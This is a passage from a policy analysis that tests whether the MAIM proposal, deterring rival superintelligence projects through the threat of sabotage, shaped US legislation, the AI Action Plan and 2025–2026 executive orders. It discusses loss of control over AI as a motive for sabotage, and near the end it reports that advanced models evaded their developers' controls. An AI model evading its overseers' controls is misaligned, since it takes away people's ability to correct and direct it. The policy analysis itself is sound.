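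### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that Congress has passed most of its AI legislation through the annual defence bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, three legal researchers, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the bill for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1535, the provision most relevant to MAIM, created a committee of senior defence officials to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists.

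The committee began as a Senate proposal. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) dates the bill to 31 July 2025, nearly five months after the MAIM paper, and gives its subject as an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Negotiators had renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by December, when DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) covered the compromise between the two houses. Kraus notes that an earlier version of the defence bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. The final law does not define the term.

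AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the whole section. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must meet at least every three months. Two of its six duties concern foreign AI. It must assess the direction adversaries are taking in AI, "including any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence", and it must analyse the threat from their use of advanced AI and develop "counter-artificial intelligence strategies to defend against such use".

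The committee has to monitor adversaries' development of AGI, but the counter-strategies are for defending against its use, which would be too late for MAIM. A Pentagon official could perhaps interpret "options" for defence to include disabling a foreign project early, but Congress did not ask for this. None of the duties expressly requires the committee to consider whether America's own pursuit of AGI might provoke an attack.

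A search of the section for terms related to MAIM finds nothing relevant. "Deter" appears only as part of "determines", in phrases that let the defence secretary or the committee add to a list. The duty to monitor foreign projects resembles part of MAIM without naming it, but the parallel is weak, because a defence ministry would want to know about a rival's AGI whatever it thought of deterrence.

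Congress ordered the Pentagon to study AGI but did not prescribe the study's conclusions. The committee must report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, and its authority ends on 31 December 2027. The report may have a classified annex, which would presumably contain any plan for sabotage. But if the Pentagon had adopted MAIM, it would have some reason to hint at the threat in the public part, because it would want rivals to know about it.

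### Protecting AI from sabotage

Elsewhere, the defence act treats sabotage as something to prevent. According to Kraus, section 6601 directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to develop guidance for protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by nation-states. This conflicts with the paper's advice against fortification, but only mildly, because companies that followed the guidance might still be quite exposed to Chinese intelligence.

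The congressional measures on chips resemble the paper most, but their resemblance is the weakest evidence of its influence. John Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, told the June 2025 hearing that his Chip Security Act would "require location verification on advanced AI chips" and make companies alert the government when they detected diversion. Beall supported it, citing an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips to China in one year. MAIM would require the United States to judge how much computing power a Chinese project had, and location checks could help with that, but Moolenaar argued for them only as a way to stop smuggling. Beall also recommended the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop China from renting restricted chips through cloud services. A member had introduced that bill in the previous Congress, before the paper was published.

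| Measure | Status when discussed | Duty or aim | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535, on foreign AGI | Law | Assess adversaries' "pursuit or development" of AGI | Weak unnamed parallel to deterrence |
| Section 1535, on counter-strategies | Law | "Defend against such use" of advanced AI | Silence on sabotage |
| Section 6601 | Law | Guidance against theft or sabotage by states | Contrary policy, mild |
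| Outbound investment rules | Law | Restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips | Weak unnamed parallel to nonproliferation |
| Sections 1532 and 6604 | Law | Keep DeepSeek's AI out of defence and intelligence systems | Silence |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | "Require location verification on advanced AI chips" | Unnamed parallel to nonproliferation |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bill from the previous Congress | Stop China from using restricted chips through the cloud | Unnamed parallel, older than the paper |
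| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Bar federal use of Chinese and Russian models | Silence |
| AGI Safety Act | In preparation | Require AGI "to be aligned with human values" | Silence |

The descriptions of the bills come from members and witnesses at the June 2025 hearing, and the final texts may differ. Kraus considers the investment rules perhaps the act's most significant step away from China. They build on an order President Biden issued in 2023.

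None of these measures would direct anyone to stop a foreign superintelligence project. The AGI Safety Act might have come closest in spirit, because Raja Krishnamoorthi, who was drafting it, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe. An American law could not enforce that in China, and he did not say how else it could be enforced there.

### The commission after 2024

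In February 2025, a month before the paper came out, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was still promoting its proposal for a Manhattan Project, which the paper criticized. Axios (2025) interviewed the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another member, Michael Kuiken, about the idea.

By November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had turned to other topics. Its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has chapters on manufacturing, space, supply chains, energy and Taiwan, but none devoted to AI. None of the commission's six hearings that year had AI in its title. The report's introduction names AI and quantum computing as technologies that could strengthen China's military and intelligence services, but does not mention AGI or a Manhattan Project.

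This change of subject does not show whether the commission kept, revised or dropped its recommendation in 2025 or 2026. All 12 members, still including Schriver and Kuiken, approved the 2025 report's 28 recommendations. If the commission did drop the idea, that would be good evidence of the paper's influence only if the commission gave the risk of sabotage as a reason. It could easily have had other reasons. For example, Nunn told the June hearing that the Stargate project was putting $500 billion into AI, and spending on that scale might make a government programme look unnecessary.

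The introduction does contain both "sabotage" and "deterrence", but there the commission is accusing China of sabotaging undersea cables and fears that several crises at once would stretch American deterrence. A passage with neither word is closer to MAIM. The commission describes Chinese hackers who have positioned themselves inside American infrastructure and could cut off power in a crisis, and calls this an "operational rehearsal for coercion below the threshold of war". MAIM also relies on being able to cut off a rival's power, but the commission did not connect the threat with AI.

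## What the AI Action Plan took up and left out

In March 2025, while officials were collecting suggestions for a national AI strategy, the CAIS Action Fund put the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to the White House. Its recommendations were based on the three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and one was that the United States should deter rivals from destabilising AI projects. The administration published its strategy, the AI Action Plan, that July. Because the fund had made its recommendations to the drafters in writing, comparing them with the plan is the clearest test available of whether the proposal influenced the executive branch.

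### What the fund asked for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its request for comments in the Federal Register (2025) on 6 February and accepted replies until 15 March. The MAIM paper came out on 5 March, so the fund had ten days to turn it into policy advice. NITRD, a federal office that helped run the consultation, posted 10,068 responses on its page of comments received.

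Dean Ball, who worked on the plan at the White House, called the public comments "essential" on the day the plan came out. He thanked the commenters as a group without naming any, so his remark doesn't show that this particular comment influenced the plan.

The fund's public summary contains about eleven requests, and the full submission may include more. Under deterrence, it asked for more intelligence on foreign frontier AI, offensive cyber capabilities to "credibly deter rivals" from high-risk AI development, and stronger reporting requirements for developers of frontier models. The fund wanted the reporting requirements so that the government could anticipate new capabilities and risks. They would also serve MAIM, since Washington could hardly reassure Beijing about an American project that it did not itself understand.

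The summary includes America's threat against rival projects but omits the rivals' threat against American ones, which is what makes deterrence under MAIM mutual. The fund did not ask the administration to leave its own projects exposed, announce an escalation ladder or build data centres away from cities, and the words "malfunction" and "sabotage" do not appear in the summary. This was probably sensible lobbying, because few governments would welcome advice to stay vulnerable. Even if the drafters had accepted every request in the summary, they would have adopted a policy closer to ordinary military superiority than to a balance between two countries.

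### Request and plan compared

Three other submissions help show how unusual each request was. *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney's employer. IFP (2025) came from the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank. Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and their table entries cover the submission's summary of recommendations.

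| CAIS Action Fund's request | What the plan contains | Outcome | Others who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust export controls on AI chips | New controls on parts of chipmaking equipment; pressure on allies to match American rules | Taken up | IAPS, IFP, Chilukuri and colleagues |
| Mandatory location verification for advanced chips | An instruction to "explore" it | Partly taken up | IAPS, IFP |
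| Stronger enforcement of export controls | Joint work by the Commerce Department and intelligence officials | Taken up | IAPS, IFP |
| Licensing and notification regime for controlled chips | Nothing | Left out | None |
| Possible new role for the AI Safety Institute in export enforcement | Testing and standards work for its successor | Left out | None |
| More intelligence on foreign frontier AI | An instruction to collect and share it | Taken up | IAPS |
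| Offensive cyber capabilities to deter risky projects | Nothing | Left out | None |
| Stronger reporting requirements for developers | Nothing | Left out | None |
| More domestic production of AI chips | Continued support for American chip factories | Taken up | IAPS, for critical components |
| Easier immigration for AI talent | Nothing | Left out | IFP, Chilukuri and colleagues |
| Guaranteed drone and robotics supply chains | Meetings with industry to identify problems | Partly taken up | None |

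The AI Action Plan took up four of the eleven requests in full and two in part, and left out five. Three of the four it took up in full were about chips.

Even on chips, the drafters changed what the fund had asked for. The fund wanted location verification to be mandatory, but the drafters told agencies only to look into using it. The fund was mainly worried about "rogue actors", while the drafters wanted to keep chips out of "countries of concern" and away from foreign adversaries. Hendrycks had doubts about cutting China off completely. The plan's chip measures therefore use much the same methods as the paper's but have a different target.

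The plan did not adopt the fund's suggestion that the AI Safety Institute enforce export controls, which was unusual enough that adopting it would have been a real sign of influence. The administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the plan gave it many other jobs, from testing models for weapons risks to studying Chinese censorship.

The only deterrence request that the AI Action Plan took up was for intelligence. The plan told agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" with possible national security implications, and named the Energy Department and the National Security Council among those that should cooperate. The wording is close to the fund's, but the instruction appears in a section on getting American organisations to adopt AI faster, directly after an instruction to compare how far American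 and rival security agencies have adopted it. The drafters seem to have wanted to know whether the country was keeping up. Under MAIM, a government would need the same intelligence to decide when to object to a foreign project and what to disable.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is a simpler explanation for this item than the fund's submission. The Chinese company had surprised many policymakers, which gave the administration a reason to want better warning regardless of any theory of deterrence.

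### No threat against foreign projects

The AI Action Plan uses none of the terms that would reveal a discussion of MAIM. "Malfunction", "MAIM", "sabotage" and "superintelligence" do not appear, and a search for "deter" finds only "determined", in a passage about the attackers that American data centres have to withstand. The plan does not use the term "AGI" either.

The passages on rival states contain no such threat in other words either. The AI Action Plan says AI will become more useful for both "cyber offense and defense", the closest it comes to the fund's request for offensive capabilities. The recommendations that follow are all defensive, such as a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about threats. The plan also discusses disruption by foreign rivals, but this refers to America's chip supply.

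The AI Action Plan makes its plainest threat against allies. If they sell adversaries technology that the United States restricts, it proposes secondary tariffs and a rule that extends American export controls to some foreign-made goods. Coercion was clearly acceptable in a public document, although tariffs are much easier to threaten openly than cyberattacks.

Of the other submissions, IAPS's came closest to the fund's request. IAPS wanted the Director of National Intelligence to assess adversaries' computing resources, talent and leaders' intentions, along with "contingency measures for restricting adversarial AI systems when required". The phrase could mean disabling a Chinese system in China or only banning it from American networks. The AI Action Plan called for assessments of adversaries' AI but did not mention contingency measures of either kind.

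The drafters may have had reasons for the omission unrelated to MAIM's merits. Ball described the plan as a list of steps that agencies could take in the next one to three years with existing money and legal powers, and officials may have thought superintelligence was further off than that. But Jack Clark of Anthropic had told Congress a month earlier that extremely powerful AI could arrive by early 2027, so the short horizon does not fully explain the omission. Secrecy does not fully explain it either, since the drafters could have stated the threat without revealing any plans for cyberattacks.

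The plan also says almost nothing about the other motive for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. It acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposes a research programme on interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and control, because unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The passage treats control as a matter of reliability and does not suggest that a foreign laboratory's loss of control could endanger the United States.

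### Reporting by American developers

The fund's request for reporting requirements had little chance. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required companies training the largest models to report to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The AI Action Plan describes that order as the beginning of "an onerous regulatory regime". It calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" the developers, but does not require them to take part. According to *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the plan applies primarily to the government and not to the private sector.

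In a collection of reactions from IAPS researchers, Delaney wrote that the plan provides for "meaningful oversight of adversary AI development" but relatively little transparency from domestic developers. He thought this mattered because American companies' unreleased models are ahead of anything US adversaries have. He suggested legal protection for whistleblowers as a simple first step.

The gap also matters for MAIM because an administration that followed the plan might learn of fully autonomous AI research at a Chinese laboratory before it learned of such research at an American one. It might therefore not know why a rival was making threats.

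### Two meanings of dominance

The plan and the paper conflict most obviously over "dominance". Hendrycks and colleagues warn against an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". In the plan's introduction, the White House describes a race for "global dominance" and calls the document "our roadmap to victory".

Before the paper existed, an executive order of 23 January 2025 had made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's AI dominance, and the administration requested comments on how to do so. The plan's pursuit of dominance conflicts with MAIM, but its drafters need not have considered and rejected MAIM to adopt that aim. The fund was asking them to add MAIM, a theory about the danger of seeking dominance, to a strategy for achieving it.

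Most other commenters accepted the aim of American AI dominance. OpenAI (2025) opened its proposals with a quotation from the January order, and Chilukuri and colleagues began by calling AI dominance crucial to security and the economy. Scale wanted to "cement that position for decades to come", although Alexandr Wang, who still ran the company, put his name to a paper at about the same time on why rivals would not tolerate a bid for lasting American dominance.

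The two documents may mean different things by "dominance", though. The AI Action Plan says that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It compares the competition to the space race, and much of its third part is about selling American chips, models and software to allies. This is mostly market dominance. China would dislike it, but it is hard to imagine Beijing attacking a data centre because other countries were buying American software.

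*Superintelligence Strategy* also favors the West. It aims to "ensure that the broader Western world remains at the forefront", so it does not object to an American lead as such, but it expects rivals to resist a lead so large that nobody can contest it. The president's phrase "unquestioned and unchallenged" comes close to describing such a lead, and the plan also says America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world. A Chinese official reading the plan would have to guess which kind of lead Washington wanted, and MAIM depends more on that guess than on what the drafters intended.

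### Private companies and open models

The plan agrees with the paper in one important respect. It does not propose a Manhattan Project for AI, by name or in substance, and calls for conditions in which "private-sector-led innovation can flourish".

The Action Plan's drafters, however, rely on companies because they think government rules slow innovation. They never argue that a state project would alarm China. Their preference for companies is also less reassuring to a rival than it may seem. Hendrycks and colleagues write that large corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". The drafters also want the Pentagon to arrange priority access to private computing power in a national emergency, which would make it harder for an enemy to treat a company's data centre as purely civilian.

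The plan is closer to the hands-off strategy, which the paper also rejects. It differs from that strategy in calling for restrictions on chips, but is close to it on developers, leaving the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". It also encourages open models, citing the strategic value they would have if the rest of the world adopted them as standards, which it says might happen.

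The plan's support for open models conflicts with the paper's nonproliferation part, since terrorists can download an open model as easily as allies can. IFP also supported open models, but thought the country should secure those with abilities that strongly favour offence in areas such as hacking and biotechnology. The plan does not include that exception. It does propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to turn a model's instructions into a pathogen.

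Exports raise a similar problem, because more chips in more countries are harder to track. According to CNAS (2025), the plan made official a shift from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it, after the administration had withdrawn President Biden's worldwide limits on chip access and announced large deals with Gulf states. The plan does require export deals to meet American security standards, and checks on the chips' location would help if agencies did more than explore them.

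### Data centres that can resist a state

The AI Action Plan calls for military and intelligence data centres to be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This is the plan's most direct conflict with MAIM, which advises against fortification.

The conflict is narrower than the two statements suggest, because the plan's statement covers data centres where agencies use AI on secret information. MAIM applies to those where developers build superintelligence, which for now belong to private companies. For those companies, the plan only calls on agencies to help them guard against hackers, insiders and other risks. Hendrycks also wants protection against insiders. The two sets of data centres could still overlap. Bill Anderson-Samways, one of the IAPS researchers, wanted contractors to train and fine-tune military models on the secure sites as well as run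 them there. If the most advanced models ended up there, the government would be fortifying data centres that, under MAIM, it should leave vulnerable.

Security against theft is separate from security against sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats protecting model weights as a priority, because a terrorist group that stole them would have the model. A data centre could guard its weights closely and still depend on a power plant that a foreign cyberattack could shut down. A government could in principle accept both the plan's concern about theft and the paper's advice on vulnerability by protecting the weights without adding protection to the electricity supply. The plan's drafters show no sign of wanting this. They describe the grid as a cornerstone of national security and want foreign adversaries' equipment kept out of the energy and telecommunications systems that AI depends on.

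Other commenters had pressed for more protection. IFP warned that adversaries could "easily" sabotage American AI infrastructure, which is also one of MAIM's premises. But IFP drew the opposite conclusion from MAIM's and asked the Pentagon to build a pilot data centre that could withstand routine attacks from the best state hackers. IFP wrote that no AI training centre had reached that level, though one probably could within a few years. The drafters' standard was therefore still a goal in 2025, and American AI would remain vulnerable for some time regardless of the plan's wording.

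The plan also offers federal land for data centres, which could put some of them far from cities, as the paper recommends. But the offer was meant to speed up construction and get around environmental rules. IFP had suggested federal land for much the same reason, since local governments have less control there.

### Why the matches prove little

The drafters accepted four requests in full, and these were the ones they were most likely to hear from someone else too. Location verification, which they accepted in part, also had other supporters. Onni Aarne of IAPS says that he and a colleague wrote the first full report on the idea in 2024. IAPS cited that report when it asked the White House for a feasibility study. It also asked for better cooperation between intelligence agencies and the officials who enforce export controls. IFP wanted to let companies in smuggling hotspots buy more chips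 if the chips could report their location. It calculated that smugglers could get 100,000 advanced chips under the existing rules by setting up 60 shell companies, each of which could order 1,700 without a licence.

The drafters would have received these suggestions from others even without the CAIS Action Fund's submission. The fund may have strengthened the case for them slightly, but its contribution cannot be separated from everyone else's.

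Several organisations found their own ideas in the plan. Scale was happy that it closely reflected the company's recommendations (*The U.S. AI Action Plan*, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had also submitted comments (ARI, 2025). In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, MacKenzie listed seven of the group's proposals that he saw in the plan, including stronger export controls and tests for national security risks. The Institute for Security and Technology, which had submitted its comments in February, before the MAIM paper came out, saw many of its issues reflected in the executive orders issued around the plan (IST, 2025). The plan is so broad that nearly any serious commenter could find something familiar in it. These organisations may all be right that it contains what they asked for, but they cannot all have been the reason.

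The plan does not mention immigration, although the fund, IFP, and Chilukuri and colleagues had all asked the administration to bring in more foreign AI researchers. IFP pointed out that most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, but President Trump had campaigned on restricting immigration. The administration seems to have taken suggestions that fitted what it already wanted, which predicts the plan's contents better than how many groups asked for something.

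The item on drones and robots may be the most likely case of the fund's influence. The drafters promised to look into secure drone and robotics supply chains, which neither IAPS nor IFP had asked for. But American officials had worried for years about depending on Chinese drones, and others among the 10,068 commenters may have raised the subject. It is also one of the parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* least related to MAIM.

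### What experts noticed

Experts who reacted to the plan mostly discussed what was in it. Full reactions from three organisations connected to MAIM or its authors contain nothing about deterring foreign AI projects, though others may have raised the subject elsewhere.

Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project welcomed the plan on the day of its release. In SCSP (2025), its president, Ylli Bajraktari, called it a critical component for "winning the techno-economic competition of the 21st century". Scale, which Wang had left by then, looked forward to "cementing American dominance". The company's advice in March had four themes. The first, "Protect", was about enforcing export controls and was the closest to the paper. In July, Scale mentioned only the other three.

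The IAPS collection is more informative, because two of its eleven contributors, Delaney and Peter Wildeford, had criticised MAIM but did not mention it there. Wildeford praised the administration for recognising how transformative AI could be and wanted more urgency about chip smuggling. The collection mentions sabotage only as a threat to American AI. Shaun Ee thought it would be a shame to invest enormously in AI only for an adversary to steal or, worse, sabotage the results.

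Jenny Marron, also of IAPS, doubted that the security measures would get as much attention as the rest of the plan. The three executive orders released with it covered only the parts that promote American AI, and agencies with shrinking budgets would have to choose what to do first. If she was right, even the intelligence work that overlaps with the fund's request might produce little.

Among legal researchers, Basumallik and colleagues approved of the plan's attention to weapons risks, interpretability and technical standards. One commentary in the insurance trade press, Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), said in its headline that the plan did not address AGI or superintelligence. Its author worried that AI systems might pursue goals their developers never intended, and that a fierce race to exceed human intelligence would make this worse.

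Oliver Guest of IAPS came closest to the fund's position. He called monitoring foreign AI projects critical because more warning would help American leaders plan "any responses that are needed", but he did not say what those responses might be. In a separate comment, he and Joe O'Brien objected that the plan's focus on beating China played down the danger of AI that no human controls, which they called a possible "shared competitor". They suggested that the United States and China might agree to keep features that make today's systems fairly easy to control, such as writing out their reasoning in human language. Hendrycks would probably welcome such an agreement but doubt that it would hold without the threat of sabotage.

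## US executive documents after the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan contained no threat against foreign AI projects. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the Trump administration issued at least seven more documents on AI or on national security in general. In them, officials openly threaten enemies, boast of destroying a foreign nuclear programme and compare an AI effort to the Manhattan Project. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires a threat against AI development itself, so threats against hackers or invaders do not qualify, though passages like these can resemble it.

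### The Genesis Mission

In the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (24 November 2025), President Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Superintelligence Strategy* had warned against a Manhattan Project for AI more than eight months earlier.

The order directs the Energy Department, which grew out of the original Manhattan Project, to build a shared computing platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, government scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers will use it to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of an experiment. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion, critical materials and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show it working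 on one of them. In the department's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), officials said they aimed to double the productivity of American science.

The mission does not aim at superintelligence, unlike the project that Hendrycks and colleagues warned against, and the order contains none of the five search terms. The mission also spreads the work among national laboratories, universities and companies. Outsiders must pass strict vetting and comply with export controls, but officials must look for opportunities to collaborate with scientists abroad, which a government trying to monopolise a decisive technology would be unlikely to do.

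The mission is a research programme and differs from what the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024. The commission wanted AI companies to receive multiyear contracts and priority for supplies, but the order provides neither. Its programmes also depend on money appropriated by Congress.

The name "Manhattan Project" could still matter, because MAIM depends on what rivals believe. Trump opened the order by describing a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, and a Chinese analyst who read that alongside the name might not be reassured by the list of fusion and biotechnology problems. The use of AI agents in research could add to the suspicion. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for states to deter autonomous research that improves AI, whereas the Genesis agents are meant for science in general. But the list also includes better semiconductors, which would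 speed up AI.

The comparison is also some evidence that the paper had limited influence at the White House. The energy secretary was making the comparison when the paper came out, and the president put it into an official order that November, after the paper had warned against it. Officials may not have known the argument, or they may have thought the name alone was harmless.

### A balance of power without AI

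The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) is dated November but came out in December, according to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* from the think tank CSIS. One of its principles, close to the reasoning behind MAIM, is that the United States cannot let any nation become "so dominant that it could threaten our interests" and will work with allies to stop dominant adversaries from emerging. In the same passage, the administration rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself".

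Applied to AI, this principle would give Washington a reason to stop a Chinese bid for superintelligence and Beijing the same reason to stop an American one. The strategy does not apply it to AI. The principle restates the balance of power, an idea much older than computers, so the resemblance is very weak evidence that the drafters had read about MAIM.

Where the documents discuss AI, they treat it as an advantage to keep. They call for American technology and standards to "drive the world forward", and for more research to preserve the country's lead in AI and other military technologies. They also direct intelligence agencies to monitor technological advances around the world, which would include foreign AI, but this instruction appears in a paragraph on supply chains and critical minerals. The passage on China describes economic and technological preeminence as the surest way to prevent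 a large war, whereas the MAIM paper predicts that rivals will attack if one country's lead becomes too great.

The strategy conflicts with MAIM most clearly on vulnerability. In a passage on infrastructure, the White House says it wants a country that no adversary can "hold at risk", which in effect means one whose power plants and networks are safe from foreign attack. Under MAIM, rivals must remain able to attack those power plants. But any government would want to protect its infrastructure, so the conflict does not show that officials considered MAIM and rejected it.

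### Speed at the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. The strategy aims to make the military an "AI-first" fighting force and to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wanted the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. His slogan, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, was "Speed wins; speed dominates." He also ordered seven showcase projects, including AI agents for managing battles and a scheme for turning intelligence into weapons within hours. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's alert *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy was one of three memoranda issued that day, and Hegseth gave a speech about it three days later.

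Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers intend. This is relevant to the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, although he was writing about adopting models that companies already sell and did not mention superintelligence. If China's defence ministry had published the same sentence, supporters of MAIM would probably have quoted it as a reason to watch Chinese projects more closely.

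The word "deter" appears in the strategy only in the description of Project Grant, one of its seven projects. The project is supposed to replace "static postures and speculation" with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This wording is vague, but it seems to mean using AI to improve deterrence in general. The description does not identify foreign AI projects as something to deter.

The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) followed two weeks later, on 23 January. It mentions AI once, as a technology that could help the arms industry produce more. The department plans options to "deter or degrade" cyber threats to the United States, which is ordinary cyber deterrence. The stated goal "is not to dominate China", yet Hegseth had just ordered military AI dominance. The two are compatible if he wanted a better-equipped army rather than power over Beijing, but China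 would have to trust that this was his aim.

The strategy relies on deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail. MAIM similarly works by making the attempt look futile. The Pentagon's planners applied denial to the chain of islands off China's coast but not to AI. This omission suggests that they did not see a race to superintelligence as one of the country's main defence problems, though the evidence is weaker because Hegseth covered AI separately that month.

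### A general threat in cyberspace

The administration made its most open threat in its national cyber strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*. It released the strategy on 6 March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy*, 2026), five days after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Under the heading "Shape Adversary Behavior", the administration promises to use both offensive and defensive cyber operations, and to encourage private companies to identify and disrupt enemy networks.

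CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* quotes a warning that adversaries are "on notice" about the skill of America's cyber operators. The warning follows a list of the operators' successes, including support for the operation against Iran's nuclear sites. CSIS adds that previous administrations had kept largely quiet about the country's offensive cyber capabilities.

A year after the CAIS Action Fund asked for offensive cyber capabilities, the administration was publicly promoting them, but not as a way to deter risky AI projects. General cyber deterrence means responding to people who attack the United States or threaten its interests, whereas under MAIM the United States would disable a country's AI project because it was getting close to superintelligence, even if that country had attacked nobody. The same hackers could do both, so the capability is very weak evidence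 of which purpose officials had in mind.

The reference to Iran is more relevant, because Hendrycks and Khoja had compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The administration celebrated the June 2025 bombing of that programme in both the National Security Strategy and the National Defense Strategy. The bombing showed that the administration was willing to destroy a rival's dangerous technology before it was finished, but neither strategy suggests treating a foreign AI laboratory the same way. One good reason for caution is that China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

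Officials again focused on using and protecting AI. SecurityWeek quotes their promise to adopt and promote "agentic AI", systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. CPO Magazine reports that they also want better defences for AI data centres. That goal conflicts mildly with the paper's advice on fortification.

### Why Washington began to review new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order under which the government can examine the most capable AI models before release if their developers agree. It tells the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can hack. Participating developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any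 mandatory licence or permit. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government and industry can find software flaws and decide which to repair first.

Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Industry leaders had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Some of them had an obvious interest in lighter rules. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),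 an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) traces the change of policy to three developments. Anthropic had revealed that its model Claude Mythos was extremely good at finding software flaws that attackers could use to break into important systems. Advanced models had evaded their developers' controls. And in February, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts.

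The hacking ability of Mythos and similar models explains most of the June order. The threshold for review depends on hacking ability alone, and much of the rest of the order concerns repairing government and civilian networks. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also stresses that such models can find unknown flaws and exploit them with little human help. Models that evade their controls may have made officials more nervous, but the order does not require anyone to test for such evasion.

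None of these three developments was fear of a rival's superintelligence. Fear of China did play a part, as a reason both for and against review. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official quoted by Klare, thought Beijing might be closer to its own version of Mythos than many policymakers hoped. If he was right, the government needed to find and fix flaws quickly. But Trump had postponed the May signing because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026) cites an Associated Press report of similar concern about losing ground to China.

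Officials therefore had in mind a rival that might hack American hospitals and banks or overtake American companies. The order calls for repairing the flaws and continuing to innovate. It contains nothing about preventing China from building a model like Mythos, and it does not use the words "deter" or "deterrence".

In one respect the order moves towards the CAIS Action Fund's request for stronger reporting by developers, which the AI Action Plan had left out. Under the new framework a company can ask the government about a model that is still in development, so officials may learn earlier what it can do. But the scheme is voluntary and examines only hacking ability, so a company could automate its AI research without telling the government. The parallel is weak, and Mythos explains it much better than the fund's submission does.

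### Guarding American AI and watching everyone else's

On 5 June (6 June according to Klare), three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government with a national security role.

Klare reads the two June directives as a turn towards caution, while Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as putting speed of adoption first. Both readings are reasonable, because Klare compares the directives with Trump's earlier hands-off policy and *Speed Over Caution* compares the memorandum with the Biden-era one it replaced. The memorandum directs agencies to buy the newest models from several suppliers without delay, and also requires those models to be tested, steerable and controllable.

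The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic clearly influenced the memorandum. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, and Anthropic refused a month later. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can switch off, weaken or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

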